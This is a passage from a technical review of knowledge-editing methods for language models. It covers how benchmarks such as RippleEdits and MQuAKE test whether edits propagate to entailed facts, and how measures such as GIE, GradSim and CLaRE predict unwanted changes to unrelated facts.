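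The mask experiments don't fully rule out the first explanation. The mask removes weights in the edited layer, before the attention heads read its output. Removing the source of a signal also removes the attention to it, so the reversals don't show whether the edit depended on excess attention or only on the signal's content. Replacing the attention weights directly, as Wang and colleagues did, separates the two more cleanly, but they used that experiment to explain spillover. The blocking result is limited in a similar way. ROME had to work through a layer with a tenth of its weights missing, and 38% of the edits still succeeded, so the masked weights are important to editing but not strictly necessary.

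The SADR results also count against the strongest version of the claim. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty's strength by a factor of 16 on a sample of 500 facts, and efficacy stayed at 99.8%. Edits can evidently succeed even when the search penalizes every attention head that exceeds the normal maximum. But neighborhood scores with the edited fact placed before the prompt hardly improved as the penalty grew, staying between 49% and 51%, and the restriction had already made the new answer less probable on rephrased prompts. Extreme attention to the subject therefore seems unnecessary, though some increase may still be part of how these edits work.

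SADR measures attention only on the prompt used for the edit, with various random texts in front, but the spillover occurs on other questions. This may explain why a stronger penalty didn't help. A more direct test would also apply the penalty to prompts about neighboring subjects and other attributes, and increase it until the excess attention is gone on those prompts too. If efficacy and the paraphrase probabilities remained high, over-attention would be an avoidable side effect. If they fell along with the spillover, Holmov and colleagues would be right that editors of this kind depend on over-attention.

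## Whether logically entailed facts follow an edit

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome fails if the model still places the tower in France, even if every neighboring fact is unchanged. Neighborhood prompts can't detect this, because their correct answers are the same before and after the edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2024) therefore introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit. Four of its six criteria test propagation, and the other two check for spillover.

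### Six tests of one edit

Their worked example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince | Propagation |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | Propagation |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe | Propagation |
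| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe | Propagation to another name |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | Locality |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | Locality |

*Logical generalization* relies on rules about relations. "Sibling" is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince is also Carminowe's sibling. "Location" is transitive, so a tower in Rome is also in any larger place that contains Rome.

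The two *compositionality* criteria use two-hop questions, which require the model to chain two facts. In the first, the chain starts with the edited fact and continues from the new object. If the edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, the model should give Carminowe's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. In the second, the chain starts with another fact that leads to the edited subject. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the model should name Carminowe when asked for the sibling of the label's founder.

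*Subject aliasing* uses another name for the subject and works much like a paraphrase test. *Preservation* applies only to relations that can have several objects. For example, Prince already had a sister, Tyka Nelson, and an edit that adds a brother shouldn't remove her. *Relation specificity* tests the subject's other attributes, much like the same-subject questions in the previous section.

In the compositionality II and subject aliasing tests, the correct answer is the new object. A model that has become too likely to output "Nicholas Carminowe" could therefore pass without following any chain. Compositionality I is stricter in this respect because the answer is a further fact about Carminowe.

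### How the benchmark generates its questions

Cohen and colleagues collected triples from Wikidata for three subsets. The *recent* subset has 2,000 facts that Wikidata editors had changed within 250 days after July 2022, so the training data of earlier models was unlikely to include them. The *random* subset has 1,000 facts about entities from ten popularity bands. The *popular* subset has 1,000 facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. The paper gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000.

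Edits in the recent subset use true new facts. For the other two subsets, Cohen and colleagues made false facts by taking the object from another triple with the same relation. For example, Bill Gates's spouse becomes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina.

The benchmark covers only 54 relations, each with a sentence template and a hand-written list of the other relations that depend on it. The list includes a logical rule for working out each new answer. For example, changing someone's mother should change their siblings, aunts and uncles. A program applies these rules to produce the logical generalization questions. The relation specificity questions use relations that are not on the list. For the compositionality questions, the program looks up Wikidata facts about the new object, or facts that have the edited subject as their object. Each edit has between 19 and 27 questions on average.

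Cohen and colleagues inspected 200 questions for quality. All were meaningful, in that none asked for something like the capital of a person, and 98.5% were grammatical. The inspection didn't cover whether each expected answer followed from the edit, which is harder to get right.

All of the questions in RippleEdits are within two hops of the edited fact, so the benchmark doesn't test distant facts. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an edit to the capital of France that also changes the population of Poland. A model could make this error and still get a perfect score.

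### Only successful edits count

Cohen and colleagues scored an edit only if the edited model gave the new answer to the direct question, and they used a test question only if the unedited model knew the facts behind it. For instance, if an edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, a model that can't name Carminowe's profession shouldn't lose points for failing to name the profession of Prince's sibling.

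This removes a large part of the benchmark. On GPT-J, an average of 801 of the 2,000 recent edits and 760 of the 1,000 popular edits remained, with 33% and 76% of the test questions. The scores therefore describe well-known facts better than obscure ones. They also don't measure efficacy, so an editor that succeeds half of the time can score as well as one that always succeeds. Because each editor succeeds on different edits, two editors' scores may come from different questions.

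The problem is worse in small evaluations. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies RippleEdits to LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The evaluation began with 100 popular edits. To compare two editing conditions fairly, the researchers looked only at facts that both had edited successfully. Of these, nine facts on LLaDA and eight on Dream had logical generalization questions. The two conditions scored the same, but with only nine facts, a different result on one could move the score by 11 points.

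### Results on RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT against a simple in-context edit, which puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. An answer counted as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens. The table shows accuracy on the popular subset, in percent. LG stands for logical generalization, CI and CII for the two compositionality criteria, SA for subject aliasing, PV for preservation and RS for relation specificity.

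| Model | Method | LG | CI | CII | SA | PV | RS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | ROME | 5.5 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | ROME | 36.4 | 29.4 | 41.6 | 100 | 100 | 50.8 | 59.7 |
| | In-context | 37.5 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 100 | 100 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA (7B) | ROME | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | 49.4 |
| | In-context | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 100 | 100 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
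| GPT-3 (175B) | In-context | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 100 | 100 | 83.8 | 77.7 |

The weight editors averaged 38 to 66% accuracy across all three subsets. Their averages on single subsets ranged from 38.8% for MEND on GPT-2 XL to 71.4% for ROME on GPT-NeoX.

These averages overstate propagation because they weight all six criteria equally. Subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting, and preservation was close to 100% on two of the three subsets. If we average only logical generalization and the two compositionality criteria, ROME's score on GPT-J for popular entities falls from 48.4% to 23.5%. ROME also lost more than three quarters of the subject's other attributes in that setting, so its edits did spread, but often to the wrong facts.

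Logical generalization scores vary a lot between subsets. With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on random entities and 5.5% on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on them. They call the number of facts an edit affects its "severity". For example, moving Rome to France also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city. Popular subjects average 115 Wikidata facts each, and random ones 13. However, ROME also scored only 15.2% on the recent subset, whose subjects are much less popular. The three subsets contain different mixes of relations, which may account for some of the difference.

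No weight editor did best on every criterion. On GPT-2 XL, MEND was better than ROME at logical generalization (39.1% versus 26.5%, averaged over the subsets) but much worse on both compositionality criteria.

### What the wrong answers look like

When an edited model fails a propagation question, it may be giving the old answer. To see how often this happens, Cohen and colleagues took 200 failed questions for each of six combinations of model and editing method and sorted the answers into three groups.

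| Model | Method | Old answer | Abstention | Wrong object or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| | In-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| | In-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| | In-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In at least 68% of failures, the edit disturbed the old answer without producing the right one. The model either changed to a wrong answer or abstained, with replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery".

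The sample came from the whole benchmark, including relation specificity questions, where the old answer is correct and a failure can only be a wrong change or an abstention. Among propagation failures alone, the share of unchanged answers is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

Abstentions also explain why GPT-3 scored below the much smaller LLaMA on logical generalization with in-context editing. In 100 randomly chosen questions, GPT-3 abstained on 49% and LLaMA on 28%. An abstention should count as a failure only if the edit determines the answer, which some critics of these benchmarks doubt.

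### Longer chains in MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is an independently built benchmark of questions with two to four hops. If an edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*, the model should answer that the novel's author is British. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), the commonly used set of false edits has 1,000 cases for each chain length. A second set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes over time, such as a new head of state, and nearly all of its questions have two or three hops.

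When Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J with the real changes, the model recalled the edited fact almost perfectly under every method they tested except fine-tuning. But the edited models answered the multi-hop questions far less accurately than the unedited model had answered them with the old facts. Accuracy fell further when the researchers made hundreds or thousands of edits at once.

The models improved considerably when they wrote out the intermediate facts before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This splits a two-hop question into two simple ones. The model first writes the edited fact, that Dawkins wrote *Misery*, and can then use the name in its own text to recall his nationality. Zhong and colleagues concluded that edited models have difficulty using a new fact internally, even when they can state it.

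MQuAKE's usual scoring rule is generous. Each case has three wordings of the same question and counts as correct if the model gets any one of them right. A model that answered 10% of the questions correctly could therefore pass as many as 30% of the cases. Even under this rule, *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-J scored 18.1% on the false edits with ROME, 12.3% with MEMIT and 11.5% with MEND.

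A low score doesn't show which step failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the possible causes by testing the edited fact alone, the unedited fact alone, and the two together. It does this for 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. If the model knows both facts separately but fails the combined question, the problem lies in combining them.

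The position of the edited fact may matter because ROME's edits depend on the subject's name. A question such as "In which city is the famous iron tower on the Champ de Mars?" doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the model has to identify it, and may do so only after the edited layer. This explanation is inferred from the method, and the RippleEdits results fit it only partly. With GPT-J, ROME scored 21.0% on compositionality II for popular entities, but about 50% on the other two subsets.

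### How far in-context editing leads

In-context editing had the best overall scores in RippleEdits. Averaged over the three subsets, it beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by about 12 points on GPT-NeoX. For popular entities on GPT-NeoX, most of the lead came from compositionality I and relation specificity, and the two methods scored almost the same on logical generalization.

The comparison leaves out the models on which in-context editing worked worst. Cohen and colleagues didn't report in-context results for GPT-2 XL or GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits in each subset were testable. Zhao and colleagues did report them for GPT-J, where the "Imagine that" prompt scored 26.1% on RippleEdits, compared with 48.4% for ROME. On Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to hold conversations, the prompt scored 82.0% and ROME 68.7%. Zhao and colleagues' figures for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J are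 identical to those of Cohen and colleagues for popular entities, so they probably come from that paper. If so, the in-context edits may have been tested on a different selection of questions.

On MQuAKE's false edits, the pattern across models reverses. Zhao and colleagues report that the same prompt scored 67.2% on GPT-J but only 20.6% on Vicuna-7B. The prompt beat ROME on both models, but the margins differ too much to support a general estimate of its advantage.

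Their own method, RippleCOT, adds worked examples that show the reasoning from a new fact to its consequences. On the same MQuAKE edits, it scored 81.7% with GPT-J and 87.3% with Vicuna-7B. By default, the worked examples also come from MQuAKE, so the model has seen the benchmark's style of question. On RippleEdits, it scored 89.8% with Vicuna-7B but only 47.5% with GPT-J, slightly below ROME. Worked examples are therefore not enough for every model, though Pan and colleagues found that in-context edits with examples did much better than ROME with GPT-J on a different set of related questions.

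### Newer editors and the same gap

Later weight editors have improved locality more than propagation. AlphaEdit (2025) calculates the weight change much as MEMIT does, but then removes any part that would alter the layer's output for a large sample of background keys. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) goes further by restricting how the editor computes the key and value. It removes from the key whatever the edited subject shares with most other subjects, and lets the value move only along two directions, one that promotes the new answer and one that suppresses the old one.

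SUIT improved on AlphaEdit much more in specificity than in logical generalization, though the two were measured on different benchmarks. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 in batches of 100, specificity was 74.2% for SUIT and 31.0% for AlphaEdit. On 100 popular edits from RippleEdits, logical generalization was 25.7% for SUIT, 21.0% for AlphaEdit and 18.8% for MEMIT. With a sample this small, these differences could be due to chance. All three methods scored zero on compositionality II, but few compositionality questions may have remained after filtering.

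Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, took the more direct approach of editing the consequences too. Their method mines Wikidata for rules such as "a person's mother is the spouse of their father" and keeps those that a language model rates as usually true. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the program queries the model for Carol's spouse, then edits the facts about Alice's father and mother together.

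On Llama-3-8B, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7% for MEMIT and from 19.2% to 65.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. MEMIT's efficacy fell from 99.8% to 90.0% because it handles several edits to the same subject poorly, but a modified version avoided most of the loss.

The mined rules and the test questions both come from Wikidata and cover the same relations, so the program may have edited the facts that the benchmark asks about. The gain therefore doesn't show that the models learned to draw inferences. Editing those facts directly may be good enough for someone who needs the model to be correct, provided the rules cover the consequences that matter. The gain is weaker evidence about facts that no rule covers.

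Dong and colleagues also tested why the models fail without this help. Because an edited model might reason well but disagree with Wikidata about an intermediate fact, they removed questions that depended on facts the model didn't know. With the modified MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, logical generalization accuracy barely changed, from 19.3% to 19.5%. Putting the intermediate fact in the prompt then raised it to 33.1%. For the compositionality questions, doing so raised accuracy from 33.2% to 68.4%. Much of the difficulty with two-hop questions therefore seems to come from recalling the other fact at the right moment, but logical generalization stays difficult even when the model has both facts.

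### Rating wanted and unwanted changes separately

A single average can hide whether an editor fails by changing too little or too much. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, report two rates instead. For each edit, they collect a set C of related facts that should change and a set S of related facts that should stay. Writing f for the original model and f′ for the edited one, they define

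positive ripple rate = (1/|C|) Σ_{i ∈ C} 1[f′(sᵢ, rᵢ) = oᵢ′]

negative ripple rate = (1/|S|) Σ_{j ∈ S} 1[f(sⱼ, rⱼ) = oⱼ and f′(sⱼ, rⱼ) ≠ oⱼ]

The bracketed expression equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The positive rate measures propagation as the share of entailed facts for which the edited model gives the right new answer. The negative rate measures spillover by counting facts that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it.

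They used five editors to make edits from RippleEdits to GPT-J, changing only the target fact each time. One editor, GLAME, uses a knowledge graph to account for connected facts when making an edit. The figures are percentages.

| Editor | Entailed facts updated | Other related facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
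| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

On average, the editors updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and damaged 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. The second rate understates the damage to facts the model answered correctly before editing, because it divides by all the facts that should have stayed the same, including those the model already got wrong. If the model had answered 80% of them correctly, a rate of 64.7% would mean that editing damaged about 81% of those correct answers.

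More propagation doesn't necessarily mean more spillover. GLAME had the highest propagation and the least spillover. AlphaEdit came second on propagation but had the most spillover, even though it is designed to protect existing knowledge. Its protection depends on a general sample of background facts, which may not include those closest to the edit.

Huang and colleagues also found that spillover and propagation correlated with how close the facts' keys were. Spillover was more common when the facts that should stay unchanged had keys close to the edited fact's key or to one another. Propagation was highest at moderate closeness and could fall when the keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers.

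These propagation rates are much higher than the 5.5% that Cohen and colleagues found for ROME's logical generalization on GPT-J, but the two sets of results are not comparable because Huang and colleagues wrote their own test questions around the RippleEdits edits. In a sample of 200 edits, Huang and colleagues judged 95.1% of the facts in C and 96.8% of those in S to be in the right set.

They also propose an editor that plans the changes to all these facts together, and it outperforms its rivals on most measures. But in that comparison, every method edits the related facts directly, as in ChainEdit. They acknowledge that a finite set of related facts can't guarantee that edits spread correctly to unseen ones, and suggest holding some facts back for testing.

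### Does a false fact settle what else should change?

Every test in this section assumes that researchers know which facts should follow an edit. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that they often don't. Philosophers have not agreed on a general account of how a rational person should revise their beliefs after learning something new, and Hase and colleagues say this problem also applies to model editing. They list 12 open problems, including edits with many unknown consequences and benchmark claims too imprecise to be clearly true or false.

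Logic alone doesn't determine which facts should change after an edit. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", "Rome is in Italy" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" can't all be true. A benchmark keeps the first two and drops the third, but moving Rome to France would also remove the contradiction. Logic allows that revision, so the reason to reject it is that it is improbable.

In other cases, neither choice is strange. Dong and colleagues give the rule that siblings have the same father. If an edit makes two people siblings, either person's father could become the father of both. Both results satisfy the rule, but they correspond to different events, such as one family or the other adopting a child.

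The same ambiguity affects the Prince example. In the relation specificity test, Prince's mother should stay the same after he gains a sibling. But when Cohen and colleagues explain their logical rules, they say that a change to someone's sibling should give that person the sibling's mother. A model that changes Prince's mother is therefore wrong under the test but right under the rule. If Carminowe is Prince's half-brother through their father, both mothers can stay as they were.

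A Bayesian approach replaces the single right answer with probabilities. Let E be the edited fact, F another fact, and h each possible explanation of how E came to be true. Then

P(F | E) = Σ_h P(F | h, E) P(h | E)

Suppose E is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and that there are only two explanations. Either engineers moved the tower from Paris, or they built it in Rome in the first place. Let the second be three times as likely, so the probabilities given E are 25% and 75%. Now let F be "The tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris". If engineers moved the tower, F is still true. If they built it in Rome, suppose F has a 10% chance of being true. The ideal probability is

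0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.325

If moving the tower is instead three times as likely as building it in Rome, the probability is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.775. The better answer switches from no to yes because of an assumption about events that never happened. "The tower is in Italy" has a probability of 1 under both explanations, as long as Rome stays in Italy. Facts like this one suit a benchmark with fixed answers, but the World's Fair does not.

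To test editing against this standard, Hase and colleagues made a partly artificial dataset from Wikidata, in which they control how strongly one fact predicts another. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that learns from the same data gives the right probability for each related fact after an edit. A language model trained on the data and then edited fell short of this reasoner. The comparison makes clear what should change after an edit, but only in a simplified world whose statistics the researchers chose.

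### What benchmark builders can reply

The best reply to this objection is to test edits that reflect real changes. When a country elects a new president, the other facts that change are a matter of record, so nobody needs to guess which explanation is most plausible. Weight editors still do badly on these cases. On the recent subset of RippleEdits, ROME scored between 15.2% and 27.2% on logical generalization across the four models that Cohen and colleagues tested. MQuAKE-T also consists of real changes, and the edited models could recall them but not reason from them. The objection therefore can't explain most of the failure, though it makes scores on false edits harder to interpret.

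For false edits, a benchmark can state more of the scenario. A prompt could say that Prince's family adopted Carminowe, which would settle whose mother changes. Dong and colleagues record both possible updates for an ambiguous rule, so that a user can choose between them. A benchmark could also accept any consistent set of answers, so that a model could keep Prince's mother or change her as long as its other answers about the family agreed. Benchmarks would also need to treat abstentions differently, because "unknown" is a reasonable response to a question the edit leaves open.

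None of these remedies helps much with distant facts. Cohen and colleagues left these facts out because there are so many, and because it is unclear how a program could decide which ones a given edit should affect. A person can easily decide this for the population of Poland, but after a false edit to a popular entity, such as moving Rome to France, it is much harder to say which changes are legitimate consequences and which are damage.

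## Unwanted changes to facts with no logical link to the edit

RippleEdits tests only facts close to the edited one, so it can't detect damage farther away. Several teams have looked for ways to predict which distant facts an edit will disturb. They start from the observation that two unrelated facts can have similar internal representations in a model, so that an edit to one also changes the other. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to a political fact that changes the model's answer to a question about music.

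### The same entity, or merely close inside the model

In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024; not the group that developed SADR) distinguish two kinds of spillover. An edit can change other facts about the same entity, as when changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome also changes the building material the model gives for it. An edit can also change facts about other entities whose representations are close to that of the edited entity, even if the two are unrelated.

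They argue that same-entity spillover is a special case of spillover through close representations, because facts about one entity tend to be close inside the model. The distinction still matters for testing, because a tester can list the tower's other attributes and write a question about each, but no reference work lists the facts that GPT-J represents close to the tower.

### How overlapping keys spread an edit

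For ROME and its relatives, "close" means that two subjects' keys overlap. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, work out how much of an edit reaches another fact because of that overlap. If k′ is the edited subject's key and k the other fact's, the layer's output for the other fact shifts by p times the change in the edited fact's value, where

p = k′ᵀC⁻¹k / k′ᵀC⁻¹k′

If p is 1, both facts shift by the same amount. After many edits, the total shift is the sum of one such term per edit, so small overlaps can add up.

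Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects in eleven models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some overlapping pairs. Within a model family, larger models tended to have weaker overlap. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's to French. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a p of 1.00, although different companies make them.

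Spelling offers a simpler explanation than the one Hu and colleagues suggest, which is that such pairs are related in meaning, since both men are native Russian speakers. Both surnames end in "ovsky" and both product names end in ".1", and ROME takes the key from the last token of the name. The first layer has combined little information from earlier tokens, so names with the same ending probably get almost the same key. Editing methods normally change later layers, where different pairs of names overlap, so these two examples are better evidence for the mechanism than for the damage a typical edit does.

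### Embedding similarity

Graphical Impact Evaluation (GIE), which Wang, Gu and colleagues proposed in 2024, selects the facts most similar to the edit from a large collection.

1. Take a set S of facts from a knowledge graph and write each one as a prompt.
2. Compute an embedding, a vector that represents the fact, for the edited fact e and for each fact t in S.
3. Keep the facts whose similarity to e is above a threshold τ.
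4. Edit the model and average the change in perplexity over the facts kept.

Perplexity (PPL) rises when the model gives a text a lower probability. The selection and the score are

S_sel = { t ∈ S : sim(f(e), f(t)) > τ }

R = (1/|S_sel|) Σ_{t ∈ S_sel} [PPL′(t) − PPL(t)]

where f gives the embedding and PPL′ is the perplexity after the edit. Suppose three facts have similarities of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.40 to the edited fact, and their perplexities rise by 6, 2 and 20. With τ = 0.8, GIE keeps the first two facts and gives a score of (6 + 2)/2 = 4. The average over all three is 9.3, because the worst damage is to a fact that the threshold excludes.

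The experiments used only GPT-2 XL, with 30,319 facts from a Wikidata-based knowledge graph. Wang, Gu and colleagues made up to 200 edits with eight editors and compared two measures of distance, hops in the knowledge graph and hops in a graph that links facts with similar embeddings. The table gives the average change in perplexity after 50 edits to closely connected facts.

| Editor | Distance measured in | 1 hop | 2 hops | Not connected |
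|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Knowledge graph | −0.65 | −0.75 | 2.70 |
| | Similarity graph | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.79 |
| ROME | Knowledge graph | 99.1 | 83.8 | 64.8 |
| | Similarity graph | 81.9 | 77.1 | 90.0 |

With MEMIT, distance in the knowledge graph poorly predicts which facts get worse, since only the facts with no connection to the edits got worse on average. In the similarity graph, closer facts changed more, as expected, although the differences are small. With ROME, however, facts with no connection in the similarity graph changed more than close ones. Distance may have had little effect in that case, because repeated ROME edits had damaged the model so badly that it no longer wrote coherent sentences.

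Wang and colleagues conclude that distance in the knowledge graph is not consistently related to damage. They also claim that GIE detects 90% of the total effect using 10% of the resources of the knowledge-graph evaluation. But they don't report a correlation between similarity and damage for individual facts, and they acknowledge that GIE misses part of the effect.

### Gradient similarity

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to explain why some facts entailed by an edit change with it and others don't. Their measure, GradSim, compares the weights that two facts depend on.

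1. Ask the original model a question q_x about the fact to be edited, and find how each weight would have to move to raise the probability of the current answer a_x. This is the gradient g_x.
2. Do the same for a related question q_y and its answer a_y to get g_y.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

GradSim(x, y) = g_x · g_y / (‖g_x‖ ‖g_y‖), where g_x = ∇P(a_x | q_x) and g_y = ∇P(a_y | q_y)

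Suppose a model has only three weights. Let g_x = (2, 1, 2) for "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States" and g_y = (1, 2, 2) for "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks English". Both vectors have length 3 and their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. Adding 0.01 × g_x to the weights raises the probability of the second statement by about 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If g_y were (−2, 2, 1), the dot product would be zero, and the same step would leave that probability almost unchanged.

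Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 (7B), mainly with the popular subset of RippleEdits. Gradient similarity correlated (Pearson coefficient up to 0.85) with propagation, measured by how well the model answered questions about entailed facts. On the two RippleEdits criteria that test for spillover, gradient similarity did not correlate significantly with the change in the answer's log-probability.

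Failure cases also show that an edit can spread through shared weights in ways that contradict logic. After an edit that changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the models completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients, so the edit raised the probability of the same answer for both.

Huang and colleagues later found a similar split when they tested five editors on GPT-J. Their measure of how much two facts depend on the same weights was associated with propagation for most editors, but its association with spillover was weaker.

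### CLaRE compares hidden states before the edit

Baser and colleagues designed CLaRE (Critical Layer Representation Entanglement) to predict unwanted changes in any fact, including facts from unrelated domains. It needs neither a knowledge graph nor gradients.

1. Choose the last of the layers in which earlier tracing experiments locate factual recall. This is layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.
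2. Run the model on each fact's prompt, stopping at that layer, and save the hidden state h at the last token of the subject's name.
3. Take the cosine between the hidden states of two facts.

CLaRE(i, j) = hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the state for the Eiffel Tower's city is (3, 4, 0), the state for the Louvre's city is (4, 0, 3), and the state for a fact about a singer is (4, 3, 0). Each has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 12/25 = 0.48 between the tower and Louvre states and 24/25 = 0.96 between the tower and singer states. CLaRE would rank the singer's fact as more at risk from an edit to the tower's city, even though the Louvre is more obviously related to the tower.

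To test the score, Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from MQuAKE, RippleEdits and a third collection. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two editors designed to limit damage to the rest of the model, RECT and PRUNE. They then measured the change in each control fact in two ways:

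log-probability shift = | log P′(a | q) − log P(a | q) |

logit shift = ‖ z′(q) − z(q) ‖

Here a is the model's original answer to the control question q, and z is the vector of logits, the raw scores the model gives to all possible next tokens. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted risk and observed change, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Each range covers the five editors.

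| Model | Log-probability shift: GradSim | Log-probability shift: CLaRE | Logit shift: GradSim | Logit shift: CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

Baser and colleagues summarize this as an average improvement of 62%. The percentage is relative, so it looks largest where GradSim did worst, but CLaRE leads by at least 0.20 in every setting. Some of the figures need checking, because in a separate comparison of layers they report correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for the logit shift on Llama 3, with the same layer and editors, and don't explain the difference.

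The moderate correlations for GradSim seem to conflict with the null result that Qin and colleagues reported for spillover. Baser and colleagues measured only the size of each change, while Qin and colleagues also kept its sign. If close facts sometimes gain and sometimes lose probability, the signed changes can cancel out and hide a relationship. The two studies also chose their control facts differently.

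### What CLaRE saves

The largest saving is in storage. A gradient is as large as the model, so GradSim needs about 32 GB to store one fact from Llama 3, compared with about 16 KB for CLaRE's hidden state. The whole collection would take about 367 terabytes with GradSim and about 187 megabytes with CLaRE. With one saved vector per fact, a researcher can compare all 65 million pairs without running the model again.

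CLaRE was also 2.7 times faster on average for a single pair, taking 0.31 seconds compared with 0.76 to 0.92 seconds for GradSim. These timings are probably a poor measure of the difference in computation, because most of the time seems to be fixed overhead. A forward pass took about 0.1 seconds on both GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, although Llama 3 is more than five times larger, and comparing two short vectors also took about 0.1 seconds. Peak memory is more informative, at 32 GB for CLaRE and 92 GB for GradSim on Llama 3.

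| | GIE (2024) | GradSim (2024) | CLaRE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | Embeddings of facts | Gradients of answers | Hidden states at the subject's name |
| Models | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2 | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 |
| Editors | Eight, including ROME and MEMIT | ROME, MEMIT | ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, PRUNE |
| Facts | 30,319 | Two subsets of RippleEdits | 11,427, with 1,000 test pairs per model |
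| Correlation | None reported | Up to 0.85, for propagation | 0.70–0.92, for unwanted change |
| Cost | 10% of the knowledge-graph evaluation | 18–92 GB of memory per pair | 7–32 GB of memory per pair |

The two 2024 methods established that closeness inside the model matters. CLaRE is the first of the three methods with direct evidence that this closeness can be used to rank individual facts by how much an edit would disturb them, and it works before anyone edits the model.

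### What the correlation doesn't settle

A Spearman correlation depends only on rank order. Suppose one editor changes four control facts by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and another changes them by 1, 2, 3 and 4. If CLaRE ranks the facts correctly, its correlation is 1 for both editors, although the second changes the facts a hundred times as much. A high correlation therefore means that CLaRE can help locate spillover, but the total spillover could still be large.

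The choice of test pairs probably also raises the correlation. Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a broad range of logit shifts under AlphaEdit. Most pairs in the full collection score between 0.2 and 0.6, where the observed changes were negligible. In a random sample, most of the ranking would be among tiny changes, so the correlation would probably be lower.

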